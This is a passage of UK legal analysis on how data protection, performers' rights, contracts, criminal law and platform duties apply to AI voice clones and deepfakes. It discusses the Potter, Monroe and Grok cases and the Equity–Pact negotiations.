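Compensation can cover financial loss and distress, but the claimant has to prove one or the other. In the leading case, *Lloyd v Google*, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in secret. He wanted the court to award each of them the same sum for losing control of their data, without examining how the tracking had affected any individual. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2021, holding that a breach did not automatically entitle people to money. It also refused to award what Google might have paid the users for permission.

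The decision concerned an older statute, but claimants under the UK GDPR still have to show that the breach caused them damage. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal held that data protection claims have no minimum level of seriousness, in a case about police officers whose pension statements were sent to old addresses.

*Lloyd* makes a collective claim for thousands of performers difficult, because each would have lost different work. It also means that performers cannot use data protection law to recover a licence fee, as Eddie Irvine did in passing off. A voice artist can claim for bookings she lost because of the breach. If she lost none and was irritated rather than distressed, she may recover nothing, even if the company made large profits from her voice.

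### Gayanne Potter and the ScotRail announcer

Gayanne Potter's dispute is the closest real example to Case B. In 2021 Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings for the Swedish company ReadSpeaker. She says she understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later she found that the company was selling a synthetic Scottish voice called Iona, illustrated with a picture of a red-haired woman in a glen. In May 2025 she learned that the train operator ScotRail was using Iona for its announcements, according to BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*.

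Potter argued that data protection law required her consent. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with her for the use of her voice, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. LBC's *Leading voiceover artist violated by ScotRail AI announcements using her voice* reports that Potter accepts she signed standard terms giving the company rights in the recordings, but says she could not have agreed to a kind of AI that did not exist at the time.

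Neither argument is conclusive. Consent is only one lawful basis, so ReadSpeaker could try to rely on the contract or on legitimate interests. But owning a recording does not by itself give a company a lawful basis for everything it does with the voice. If ReadSpeaker told her that the recordings were for e-learning, it would have to explain why selling the voice for train announcements was compatible with that purpose.

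The ICO did not decide any of these questions and told Potter that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. She could have complained to the Swedish regulator, which applies the EU version of the GDPR. That version protects people outside the EU when the company is based there, but complaining in Sweden would have been inconvenient for someone who had heard her voice on a Scottish train. She might also have argued that ScotRail was a controller in its own right, since it chose to put the voice on its trains.

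Political pressure worked faster. Members of the Scottish Parliament raised the matter with ministers, whose government owns ScotRail. *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer* (Villegas, 2025) reported on 26 August 2025 that the operator, which previously had no plans to remove Iona, was looking for another voice. The government's transport agency said the replacement would come "as soon as practicable" (BBC News, *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*).

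The new announcer, launched in December, is also an AI voice. According to *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025), ScotRail made it from recordings of an employee, Vannessa Sloan, who spent 18 sessions in a studio. Potter's campaign got Iona replaced on the trains, but ReadSpeaker did not withdraw the voice. STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'* describes Potter as still seeking its removal, with Equity representing her.

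### Briony Monroe and mass access requests

Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old performer, has a more basic problem because she cannot show that anybody used her data. She believes that her face contributed to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose launch in September 2025 drew protests from actors' unions. Monroe told STV News that one medieval-themed picture of Tilly was strikingly like her, although the character's appearance varies between clips. Particle6, the company behind Tilly, says that it designed the character from scratch and used none of Monroe's images or personal data. Equity took legal advice on Monroe's behalf. Particle6 kept developing the character, and *Tilly Norwood finds her voice* (Priestley, 2026) described plans for a live experiment with an interactive version.

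Monroe has a claim if Particle6 used her photographs to design Tilly. If the resemblance is a coincidence, the pictures of Tilly probably do not relate to Monroe in the sense the law requires, and she has no claim. The designers may instead have used a commercial image model whose developer had trained it on pictures of Monroe among millions of others. Particle6's denial would then be honest, and Monroe would have to pursue the developer, with little hope of linking its training data to Tilly's face.

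Actors can make an access request to find out what personal data a company holds about them, which is why the actors' union Equity threatened in late 2025 to coordinate requests from its members on a large scale. The union could use the replies as evidence, and the cost of answering thousands of requests might encourage companies to negotiate a collective agreement.

The plan has weaknesses. The 2025 Act confirmed that a controller only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. A developer with billions of unlabelled pictures may reply that it cannot find one actor among them, or that she must send a photograph so that it can look for matching faces. Developers could also refuse the requests if Equity used them too openly as a bargaining tool. Controllers can refuse a "manifestly unfounded" request, and the regulator's guidance gives the example of somebody who offers to withdraw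 a request in return for a benefit.

A year later Equity was still complaining about enforcement in its petition on Megaphone UK, so the threat had evidently not solved the problem.

### Is enforcement "completely lacking"?

In 2019 the ICO ordered HM Revenue and Customs to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers because the tax authority had not obtained proper consent. It also took action against Clearview over its use of people's faces. But both cases concerned systems for identifying people, not replicas of them.

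The ICO's investigations into Grok concern issues much closer to Equity's complaint. The ICO contacted X and xAI in January 2026 and opened formal investigations the following month, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok to prevent harmful sexualised images. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* points out that these legal questions are not new. The maximum fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the women in the images would not receive the money.

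The ICO's wider enforcement record is less encouraging. It took less enforcement action in 2025 than in 2024 and concentrated on cyber attacks and poor security, according to PL&B's *Inside the ICO's new enforcement toolkit* (2026). In October 2025, for instance, it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a hack that exposed millions of people's details. Security failures are easier to prove than unlawful use of training data, and affect many more people than one cloned voice does.

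"Completely lacking" is therefore an exaggeration, but the complaint is fair when it comes to performers' livelihoods. The ICO knows about the problem, since its guidance describes the model and her avatar, but its major cases have been about other things. Belcher also thinks that the ICO already has the powers it needs against platforms that enable intimate image abuse, and that the problem is enforcement. If he is right, a new personality right would help most if people could enforce it quickly themselves, because one that depended on the ICO might fail in the same way.

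Parliament has strengthened the system a little. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to give people a way to complain, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and give an outcome without undue delay, according to CMS's *UK data protection*. The 2025 Act also lets the regulator call people to interviews and demand documents, which could help when only the company knows whose voice it copied. The Act increased fines too, but for things like marketing calls and cookies. The ICO is due to become an Information Commission with a board. Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security* predicted in July 2026 that this would happen within months.

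### The cloned narrator

The narrator in Case B would start by sending the software company an access request for her recordings, any voice profile made from them and the name of whoever supplied them. If the company says it holds nothing, she can complain to the ICO or ask a court to order a proper answer. She could also ask her old clients whether they passed her recordings on.

If the company admits using them, it would have to rely on legitimate interests, because it has no contract with her and she never consented. Selling software is a legitimate purpose, and the company could add that cheap synthetic speech helps people who cannot read print. But it would struggle to show that it needed her voice in particular, because it could have paid another narrator to record one. It also kept the clone secret from her and sold it to people who used to hire her, so on the ICO's approach she has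 a good argument that her interests outweigh the company's.

A client's ownership of the recordings would not automatically defeat this claim. But if her contract plainly stated that the client could use them to create synthetic voices, she could hardly call that use unexpected, and the company's position would be much stronger.

She could object, ask the company to erase her recordings and voice profile, and seek a court order if it refused. To get compensation, she would need evidence linking the clone to particular lost work. If a client who used to pay her £6,000 a year cancelled and said it now used the company's product, she could claim that loss. Losses from clients who stopped calling without explanation would be harder to attribute to the clone, because some would have moved to another synthetic voice anyway.

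This claim is better than her passing off claim because it doesn't require anyone to have been misled, but it doesn't give her a right she can sell. The company can delete her profile, hire a different narrator and keep the customers it gained. If it is based abroad, she may get the same answer as Gayanne Potter.

### The star, the colleague and the candidate

In Case A, a clear disclaimer would probably defeat the film star's claim in passing off, but the vitamin company would still need a lawful basis under data protection law for using his face. It would have trouble arguing that its interest in selling vitamins outweighed his interest in staying out of the advert. He could demand that the company stop using his face and claim compensation for distress or provable loss, though a court would be unlikely to award him the endorsement fee under data protection law.

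The man in Case C cannot rely on the household exemption for posting the video on the website, although he might try to for the period when he kept it to himself. He also has no plausible lawful basis for posting it. The woman could ask both him and the website to erase the video and could claim compensation for her distress. She could also complain to the ICO without paying a lawyer. However, Nelsons' *Deepfakes & Data Protection* warns that material is hard to contain once it is online.

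In Case D, the fabricated speech is inaccurate information about the candidate's political views, so in principle she has rights to correction and erasure. But a controller normally has a month to answer such a request, and she has only three days and does not know who runs the account. If a news website presented the video as genuine under a misleading headline, she could sue it, as Dale Vince sued the *Daily Mail*, but the case would not end until long after the election.

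## Performers' rights, copyright and contracts

The narrator in Case B might prefer a claim that treats her work as property instead of information. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 already gives performers something like this. They control who may record their performances and who may copy the recordings, and they can sell some of these rights. This is the closest British law comes to the property right that Equity wants. But the rights apply to recordings of something a performer actually did, and a clone of the narrator's voice can be used to read a novel she never recorded.

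### Consent, copies and credit

Performers and producers once earned their money mainly from ticket sales. CopyrightUser's *The Recorded Performance* explains that cheap recording equipment then allowed bootleggers to make and sell records of shows without permission, and the government created new rights in response. Parliament designed these rights with secret recording in mind, which explains much of how they work today.

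Section 180 of the Act defines a performance broadly, to include acting, dance, mime, music, variety acts and reading aloud from a literary work. The performance must be live, but this only means that a person actually gave it, with or without an audience. Audiobooks therefore qualify, as do scripted training videos, because even a routine script is a literary work. An unscripted interview or a holiday video probably doesn't qualify.

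Under section 182, anyone who records a live performance needs the performer's consent. Once a recording exists, the performer also has the right to control copying, the sale of copies, rental and lending, and on-demand access over the internet. These later rights are "performers' property rights" under section 191A, and the performer can license them, sell them or leave them to her children. They last for 50 years after the performance or the release of a recording of it, or 70 years after release for a sound recording. They do not depend on the performer being alive, so a dead actor's family may have a claim under them when defamation and data protection law offer the family nothing.

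Performers also have two moral rights, which protect their reputation more than their income. They can insist on being named as the performer, and they can object to derogatory treatment, meaning a distortion of the performance that harms their reputation. An editor who spliced an audiobook so that the narrator appeared to read out racial abuse would probably infringe the second right.

These moral rights cover live performances and sound recordings but not films. If a studio used AI to alter a film actor's face and lines after the shoot, she could not rely on them, even if the changes harmed her reputation. Performers also have to assert the right to be named before they can enforce it. They can waive both rights in writing, and many contracts require them to.

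### The recording and the imitation

After Peter Sellers died in 1980, United Artists put together *Trail of the Pink Panther* (1982) partly from clips and unused footage of him as Inspector Clouseau. His estate sued under the law that preceded the 1988 Act and won. Sellers had agreed to the use of his performances in the films he made them for, but the studio needed fresh consent to use them in another.

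A studio could now generate new scenes of Clouseau instead of using old footage, and the finished film might contain no recording of anything Sellers did. The Act covers indirect copies, so a clip taken from a tape of a broadcast of one of the films would still count as a copy. But a newly generated scene is not a copy, direct or indirect. In legal terms it is closer to the work of an impressionist, who can watch Sellers for years and imitate him on stage without infringing his rights.

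Copyright has the same limit. In the 1990s the director Mehdi Norowzian sued over a Guinness advert in which a man danced around his pint while it settled. The advert closely resembled Norowzian's short film *Joy*, which used jump cuts to make a dancer's movements look impossible. He lost, because copyright in a film as a recording protects only the footage, and the advertisers had shot their own. The Court of Appeal accepted that *Joy* was also a dramatic work, which has wider protection, but held that the advert had borrowed only its style and technique.

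Much of what an actor sells is style and technique. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, but nobody owns copyright in the voice itself. This rule made sense when imitation took talent, because it let performers learn from each other and kept impressionists in work. It is harder to justify now that software can produce imitations quickly and in bulk. Unlike impressionists, however, the makers of this software usually have to copy recordings to build it, which leaves them more open to legal challenge.

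### Cloning a voice, step by step

Suppose a company downloads a narrator's audiobooks and copies them onto its servers to clone her voice. If it does this in the UK without consent from her or anyone else with the relevant rights, it infringes the right to control copying, even if nobody ever listens to the copies. The company could not use the exception for computer analysis of recordings, because that covers only non-commercial research. A hobbyist who uploads five seconds of her voice has a better argument, since the right covers only the whole or a "substantial" part of a performance.

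Location matters because the Act applies to copying in the UK. A company that did all its training on American servers would have to answer to American law for that step. This was a problem for Getty Images when it sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in London. Getty dropped its complaint about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. (The government is still considering how copyright should apply to AI training.)

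The training produces a voice profile or an adjusted speech model. Getty argued that Stability's model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The High Court disagreed in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs, and Getty obtained permission to appeal. The case concerned pictures and copyright, but a judge could easily reason the same way about a voice profile, which nobody can play back. The narrator's case would be stronger if the model had memorised parts of her books and could reproduce them almost exactly.

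If a subscriber then types in a new text and the software reads it aloud, that probably infringes none of the narrator's rights. She never performed those words, so there is no recording of her performing them to copy. Her moral rights don't help either, because the company has not distorted a performance of hers or failed to credit one. Only the author of the text might have a complaint, if the subscriber had no permission to use it.

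The company may therefore infringe her rights when it copies the files in private, but not when it sells the product that replaces her. She can still sue over the copying. A court could order the company to delete its copies and pay what a licence would have cost, which is more than she could expect under data protection law. It is much less certain that the court would stop the company from selling the voice.

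When someone pastes a new face onto existing footage, the resulting video does contain a recording of a performance, but the performance belongs to the person whose body appears in it. If someone puts Kate Winslet's face on another actress in a pirated film clip, the other actress may have a claim under performers' rights and Winslet may not, even though both are victims.

### Who owns the performance

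Even when someone has infringed a right, the performer may no longer own it. The producer is the first owner of copyright in a sound recording. The producer and the principal director usually share the copyright in a film until the director's contract transfers the director's share to the production company. Actors get no share for appearing in the film.

Performers initially own their performers' rights, but a producer will often ask for those too. A broadcaster that buys a series wants to license everything in it from one company instead of tracking down forty actors. Performers can assign their property rights before they give the performance, but the assignment has to be in writing and signed. After that, the producer can sue a company that copies the recording, and the actor generally can't.

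John Enser, a copyright and media lawyer at CMS, told the Guardian in response to Equity's letter that someone who has used an actor's voice for a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that those rights may belong to a film studio, according to Inquisitr. He added that performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas and would need a new law to get them.

Enser is right about most clones, because making one usually involves copying recordings. His "probably" allows for exceptions, such as a clone built abroad or from a phone call that the maker recorded. Where a studio owns the copyright, an actor can't force it to sue. The studio may think the case is too small, be negotiating to license its library to the AI company that made the clone, or be making the replica itself.

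### False attribution

Equity wants people to be able to object to false attribution, and the 1988 Act already contains a right with that name. Under section 84, a person can object if someone falsely presents them as the author of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, or as the director of a film. The right lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

Alan Clark, a Conservative MP famous for his indiscreet diaries, used the right against false attribution to sue over a column in the *Evening Standard* in 1998. The paper had published a spoof called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" with his photograph. The text named the real author, but the judge thought that many readers would miss this and believe Clark had written the column. Clark also won his claim for passing off.

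An actor's complaint about a deepfake is different, because viewers of a fake scene in which Ian McKellen plays a wizard think he performed in it, not that he wrote the lines or directed the film. Section 84 doesn't mention performers, so a right against false attribution that suited Equity's members would have to cover being shown in a performance they never gave.

Section 84 may be more useful to the candidate in Case D. She could argue that the video falsely presents her as the author of the hospital speech, since a speech counts as a literary work once somebody has recorded it and people tend to assume that a politician's words are her own. This use of the section would be new, and a court might decide that the video shows who is speaking, not who wrote the words. The claim would also not help with the account's anonymity or the three days she has left.

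### The ballot on digital scans

Where the Act doesn't protect performers, they can still ask for protection in their contracts. This matters most for digital scans, in which cameras photograph an actor from every side and software turns the pictures into a three-dimensional model that animators can move. An actor who only stands still and turns her head when told to may not be giving a performance, in which case performers' rights wouldn't cover the scan and she would have to rely on her contract.

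Equity negotiates minimum terms so that performers don't have to bargain alone. Its main agreement for film and television is with Pact, the producers' trade body. They last renegotiated it in 2021, before generative AI was widely known. The Canary (2026) reported that the agreement still contained no AI protections in June 2026.

In late 2025 Equity asked members who work under that agreement whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure such protections. It was the union's first ballot of this whole section of its membership. According to IBC, 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers could vote, and turnout was 75.1%. *Equity film and TV performers demand AI protections in 99% vote* (The Canary, 2025) describes how Fleming, the union's general secretary, announced the result on 18 December. Of the roughly 5,800 people who voted, 99.6% said yes.

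The ballot was indicative, so it tested members' opinion but did not authorise them to refuse scans. An actor who refused one the next day might have broken her contract, and Equity could have faced a claim for encouraging her. British unions must hold a formal statutory ballot to get legal protection for industrial action, and Equity said it would hold one if Pact did not improve its offer. Turnout was well above the 50% then required in a statutory ballot, which made the threat credible.

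Pact replied that Equity wanted "future-facing protections" that went beyond the safeguards actors already have elsewhere, according to Screen Daily. The British Film Commission encourages foreign productions to film in Britain. Its chief executive, Adrian Wootton, pointed out that the result was only indicative and offered to help the two sides reach a deal.

### The 2026 agreement with Pact

Equity could compare Pact's offer with two other deals, including the new contract that the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, approved with the Hollywood studios on 4 June 2026. Wiggin (2026) notes that studios must now get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, and must protect replicas from unauthorised access and copying. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios* (2026) reports that studios must also show an "articulable business reason"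 for scanning someone, and cannot use a performer's replica to replace them during a strike. Equity said it would accept nothing less than this "global industry standard".

Equity agreed terms that month for programmes commissioned by S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Under the agreement, producers cannot digitally recreate or reuse a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent. Morning Star reports that every member who voted approved the deal, which runs until the end of 2027.

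Equity and Pact reached their own deal in November. Inquisitr, citing the trade publication Deadline, reports that it has four AI provisions, one of which covers digital replicas. Equity's public summary doesn't give the detailed terms, but EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports some of them, citing the Guardian. Producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas, get permission for each project, and restrict access to people with a legitimate business need. During a strike, they could not use any replica that requires the performer's consent.

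Permission for each project is probably the most valuable of these terms. It prevents a producer from scanning an actor for one film and reusing the scan in later films without asking again. It also addresses the worry about broad licences, because an actor who can refuse each new project keeps some control after signing the first contract.

Equity asked for, but did not get, a contractual duty to delete replicas and a requirement that producers obtain informed consent before using performances to train AI. Even if a producer needs new permission for each use, keeping the replica is risky because hackers can steal the file, staff can take copies to a new job, and a bankrupt company may have little else to sell. EconoTimes reports that Equity told its members the offer contained no explicit protection on AI training. A replica clause does not obviously cover training, since a producer could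 add an actor's scenes to the data for a general video model without making a replica of her.

Fleming, who was trying to persuade members to vote yes, nevertheless called the provisions "the best AI provisions in the business" in a statement quoted in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). The reported terms resemble the American ones on strikes and security. It is hard to tell without the full text whether they also match them on dubbing, or on the reasons a producer must have for scanning someone.

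Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer between 16 November and noon on 30 November, the day Equity publicised its open letter. The offer also raised minimum fees by 24% for the most expensive films and 9% for television, so members could vote for it without being happy with the AI terms. The result had not been widely reported by 5 December. If members accepted the offer, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

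### Strangers to the contract

A contract can impose duties only on the people who agree to it, although English law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract made for their benefit. If an actor and a studio agree that nobody may clone her voice, the studio must keep its promise, but a member of the public has no duty under the contract.

As a partial exception, a person who knows about a contract and deliberately persuades one side to break it commits a tort. An actor might therefore sue a games company that paid a studio to hand over her scan in breach of the studio's promise to her, but she would have to prove that the company knew about the promise. The exception would not help her against a person who takes her voice from a film and never deals with the studio.

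This is the main reason Equity needs a statute as well as an agreement. The union has a good record of bargaining with producers, who need actors and can expect trouble if they mistreat them. It has no such leverage over someone using an anonymous account. Contracts also don't protect people who have never signed one covering their voice or face, including almost every woman who appears in a sexual deepfake.

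The Pact agreement covers film and television but not audiobooks, and it applies only when the producer uses Equity terms.

### The narrator and the scanned actor

The narrator in Case B should begin by finding her old contracts. If she signed a publisher's standard form assigning all her performers' rights, only the publisher can sue over the copying of those recordings. If a small training company hired her by email and never sent a contract, she almost certainly still owns the rights in that work, because an assignment needs a signed document. The company would have permission to use the recordings for its training videos and perhaps little else.

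If she does own some of the rights, and the software company copied the recordings in Britain, she could sue for that copying and claim a licence fee. The company might well settle to keep a court from examining the rest of its training data. If it refused, it could pay for the old copies, delete them and argue that it was free to go on selling the voice. If it trained the clone abroad, she might have no claim under the Act. She has never dealt with the company, so she has no contract with it to rely on either. Her data protection claim is probably still the better one, though her lawyers would bring both.

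The position changes if the actor has a contract with whoever made the replica. Suppose a studio scans her for a film in 2027, on the terms that Equity and Pact have reportedly agreed, and in 2029 uses the scan without asking to put her in the background of a courtroom drama. She can sue for breach of contract and should recover at least the fee the studio would have had to pay her.

If she was scanned in 2024 under a contract that let the studio use her likeness "in any production", she might have no claim, because the contract authorises the courtroom drama. Performers' rights would add little if she had only stood still for the cameras. Her claim would be stronger if the studio animated the replica with movements captured while she was filming her Mars scenes, because it would be reusing a performance, as United Artists did with Sellers. But a contract that broad probably covers the movements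 too.

Suppose the studio from 2027 goes out of business and its liquidator sells the scan to a games company that knows nothing about her contract. Her claim against the studio is worth little because it has no money, and the games company never promised her anything. She could try data protection law. A deletion clause would have protected her better if the studio had obeyed it, because there would have been no scan to sell.

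In Case A, the vitamin company may have copied scenes from the star's films to make its advert. The studio would then have a copyright claim, though the star might not. He already has a claim in passing off and has little need for a second one.

The woman in Case C has no performers' rights in her holiday photographs, but she may own the copyright in some of them. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so she owns the copyright in her selfies, and the friend who photographed her on the beach owns it in that picture. If the video visibly reproduces a selfie, she can send the website a copyright complaint, and many large sites have procedures for handling these quickly. If the man used only the beach picture, her friend would have to make the complaint.

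## Criminal law and platform duties

The woman in Case C can report the man to the police without owning a photograph or paying a lawyer. In England and Wales it is a crime to make or share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, and since June 2026 it has also been a crime to supply software for making them. The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" is least accurate for sexual deepfakes. It is more accurate for politicians, because someone who fakes a speech about a candidate's policies may commit no offence.

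| Offence | Maximum sentence | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image without consent | 6 months | 31 January 2024 |
| Sharing one to cause distress or for sexual gratification, or threatening to share one | 2 years | 31 January 2024 |
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a "nudification" tool | 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
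| Sending a false communication | 6 months | 31 January 2024 |
| Making a false statement about a candidate | Fine only | 1983 |

### Sharing a sexual deepfake

Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes. The prosecution must prove that the person depicted did not consent and that the sharer did not reasonably believe otherwise. It does not have to prove that anyone was deceived, so a caption admitting that a realistic video is fake probably makes no difference, though it could defeat a defamation claim. The image must look like a photograph or film, so a cartoon would not count.

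The longer sentence applies if the person wanted to alarm, distress or humiliate the victim, or shared the image for sexual gratification. It also applies to threats, even if the image does not exist.

Equity's letter does not specify whether a replica has to be malicious or only unauthorised. Section 66B is a sensible model. Under it, lack of consent is enough for a conviction, and a bad motive increases the maximum sentence. A man who says he meant the video as a joke can still be guilty of the basic offence unless he proves he had a reasonable excuse. A personality right could work the same way, with consent deciding who is liable and malice increasing the damages.

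The Sexual Offences Act defines an intimate state to include sexual acts and genitals, buttocks or breasts, whether exposed or covered by underwear or a digital blur. It excludes most things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". The definition therefore applies to a fake picture of a woman in her underwear but probably not to one of her in an ordinary bikini, although both may show the same amount of skin and she agreed to neither.

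### Making one or asking for one

Making a sexual deepfake of an adult without showing it to anyone used to fall outside these offences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create such an image or ask for one. Neither offence requires a sexual or malicious motive. Small edits to a real photograph, such as brightening it, do not count if they add no nudity, sexual act or new person. Stricter laws cover sexual images of children.

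A person commits the requesting offence as soon as they ask for the image, even if nobody makes it. The offence applies wherever in the world the maker is, so police in England could pursue a man who ordered a deepfake on a foreign forum even if they could never find the person who made it. A prompt typed into a chatbot may not count as a request to a person, but a court would probably treat the user as having created the image.

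Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of a minor offence to start a case. For creating or requesting a deepfake, they have up to three years, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence. The basic sharing offence still has the six-month limit because an extension in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is marked as not yet in force. If a woman learned after a year that a man had made and posted a deepfake video of her, prosecutors could still charge him with making it, but to charge him with posting it they would have to prove one of the more serious versions of the offence, which have no time limit.

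### Nudification tools

The nudification ban in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a program or online service for generating fake intimate images. Ministers added the ban to the bill partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The maximum sentence is six times the maximum for making such an image, which is reasonable because one tool can produce images of thousands of women.

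The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer supplied the tool for making intimate images without consent. The prosecution does not have to prove what the developer was thinking. An app advertised as a way to undress women clearly meets the test. The developer of a general video generator would argue that it supplied the software for making all kinds of clips. It would also have a defence if it could prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making intimate images without consent.

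This is close to a compromise between Bosher, who wants toolmakers to be liable, and Google, which worries about the effect on creative software. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. British companies cannot avoid the ban by operating from abroad, but a foreign developer with no presence in the UK will be much harder to prosecute.

### Grok in January 2026

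X users could reply to a woman's photograph asking the Grok account to undress her, and the account would post the result publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these images showed people who presented as women. Some of the pictures may have been lawful because of the exception for things ordinarily seen in public.

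Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, dismissed as "monetising abuse", according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. Elon Musk, who owns X, accused the government of fascism and posted an AI-generated picture of the prime minister in a bikini. Kendall said she expected Ofcom to announce its next steps "in days not weeks", in a statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

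Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The same day, Kendall announced that creating and requesting intimate deepfakes would become priority offences, which platforms have to guard against in advance. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

Parliament had passed the creating and requesting offences the previous June, but they did not take effect until 6 February, so prosecutors could not use them against people who had asked Grok for images in January. Prosecutors could use the sharing offence, but it was unclear whether a user had shared an image when Grok's own account posted it. X also had a defence, because the Sexual Offences Act does not treat an internet service as sharing what people share through it.

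On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share material with one another. A chatbot that makes a picture for one user, without searching the internet or letting other users see the picture, mostly falls outside those categories. If the picture is pornographic, the company must check the user's age, but this does not protect the woman depicted.

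Ofcom was still investigating X on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It narrowed the investigation that day to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. It promised another update before the end of the year.

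### What platforms have to do

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms responsible for the systems they use to deal with illegal content. Since March 2025 they have had to assess the risk that users will see such content and take it down quickly once they know about it. They must also take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering content that involves a priority offence, including the sharing of intimate images.

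Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order a site blocked in the UK. But it does not tell platforms to remove particular posts. A victim's complaint may help Ofcom build a case against a platform without getting her video taken down.

Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and intellectual property offences are excluded. An earlier draft would also have made the largest platforms deal with some lawful material that harms adults, but ministers dropped this in 2022 after critics warned of censorship. Breaking a civil law is not enough, so a new personality right would not by itself require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas under the Act. Parliament would have to add that duty separately, or victims would have to rely on court orders.

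The rules for intimate images have become much stricter this year. On 19 February, the prime minister announced a 48-hour limit for removing them (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*), and it took effect on 29 June. A platform must have systems designed to take down a reported image, and any copies it identifies, within 48 hours. It can refuse if it thinks the image is not illegal, or that the report did not come from the person shown or someone acting for that person. Osborne Clarke notes that people who fail to comply can face personal criminal liability, but a company commits the new offence only if Ofcom first makes a formal decision against it and it then disobeys without a reasonable excuse.

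A video can spread around an office well within 48 hours. Platforms can stop some copies earlier through hash matching, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of new uploads. A woman can create the fingerprint on her own phone through a service called StopNCII, without sending anyone the image. Ofcom told platforms to have this technology, or something equally effective, in place by 30 September 2026. Hash matching cannot recognise a completely new deepfake, so a persistent abuser can generate another one. This makes it hard to keep Lisa Nandy's September pledge, reported by Equity, that abusive content would be "removed forever".

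The charity SWGfL, which runs StopNCII and the Revenge Porn Helpline, estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. That figure includes real photographs as well as deepfakes. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Online Safety Act and issued six fines. It had fined one nudification site, but for inadequate age checks.

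### Lies about candidates

There is no specific offence of making a political deepfake. Prosecutors would have to use laws on false messages or false statements about candidates, and neither covers every damaging faked speech.

Under Part 10 of the Online Safety Act, a person commits the false communications offence if they send a message conveying information they know to be false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it, and have no reasonable excuse. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes internet trolls as one of the offence's targets. The barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row says it is a minor offence that only magistrates can try.

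Misleading voters is not psychological or physical harm in any ordinary sense. A man who fakes a candidate's speech because he wants her to lose has probably not committed this offence, even if he changes thousands of votes. He might be guilty if he also wanted to cause her serious distress, since she is likely to see the video. Someone who shares it believing it is real is not guilty.

In November 2023 a fake recording seemed to capture Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, belittling Remembrance weekend. The Metropolitan Police concluded that it was not a crime. Even under the false communications offence, which came into force less than three months later, prosecutors would have had to prove that the maker meant to cause harm, for example by provoking violence.

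Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 is aimed more directly at elections. It prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct", made before or during an election to affect the result. A person who believed the statement on reasonable grounds has a defence. In *Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983*, the barristers McCafferty, Zang and Dorfman Mohajer examine how courts separate personal statements from political ones and whether the section still suits digital campaigning.

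In the best-known case, the Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat in 2010 because his election leaflets had falsely linked an opponent to violent extremists. Judges reviewing the decision confirmed that a false claim about a candidate's political position is not enough unless it also attacks his personal character. The distinction protects ordinary political argument, in which parties constantly accuse each other of secret plans, but it is much harder to defend for deepfakes. Voters can doubt a rival's claim that a candidate would close the hospital, whereas a fake video seems to show her saying it herself.

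| Fabricated speech | False statement about a candidate | False communication |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate admits taking a bribe | Probably covered | Only if the maker meant to cause harm |
| A candidate makes racist remarks | Arguably covered | Only if the maker meant to cause harm |
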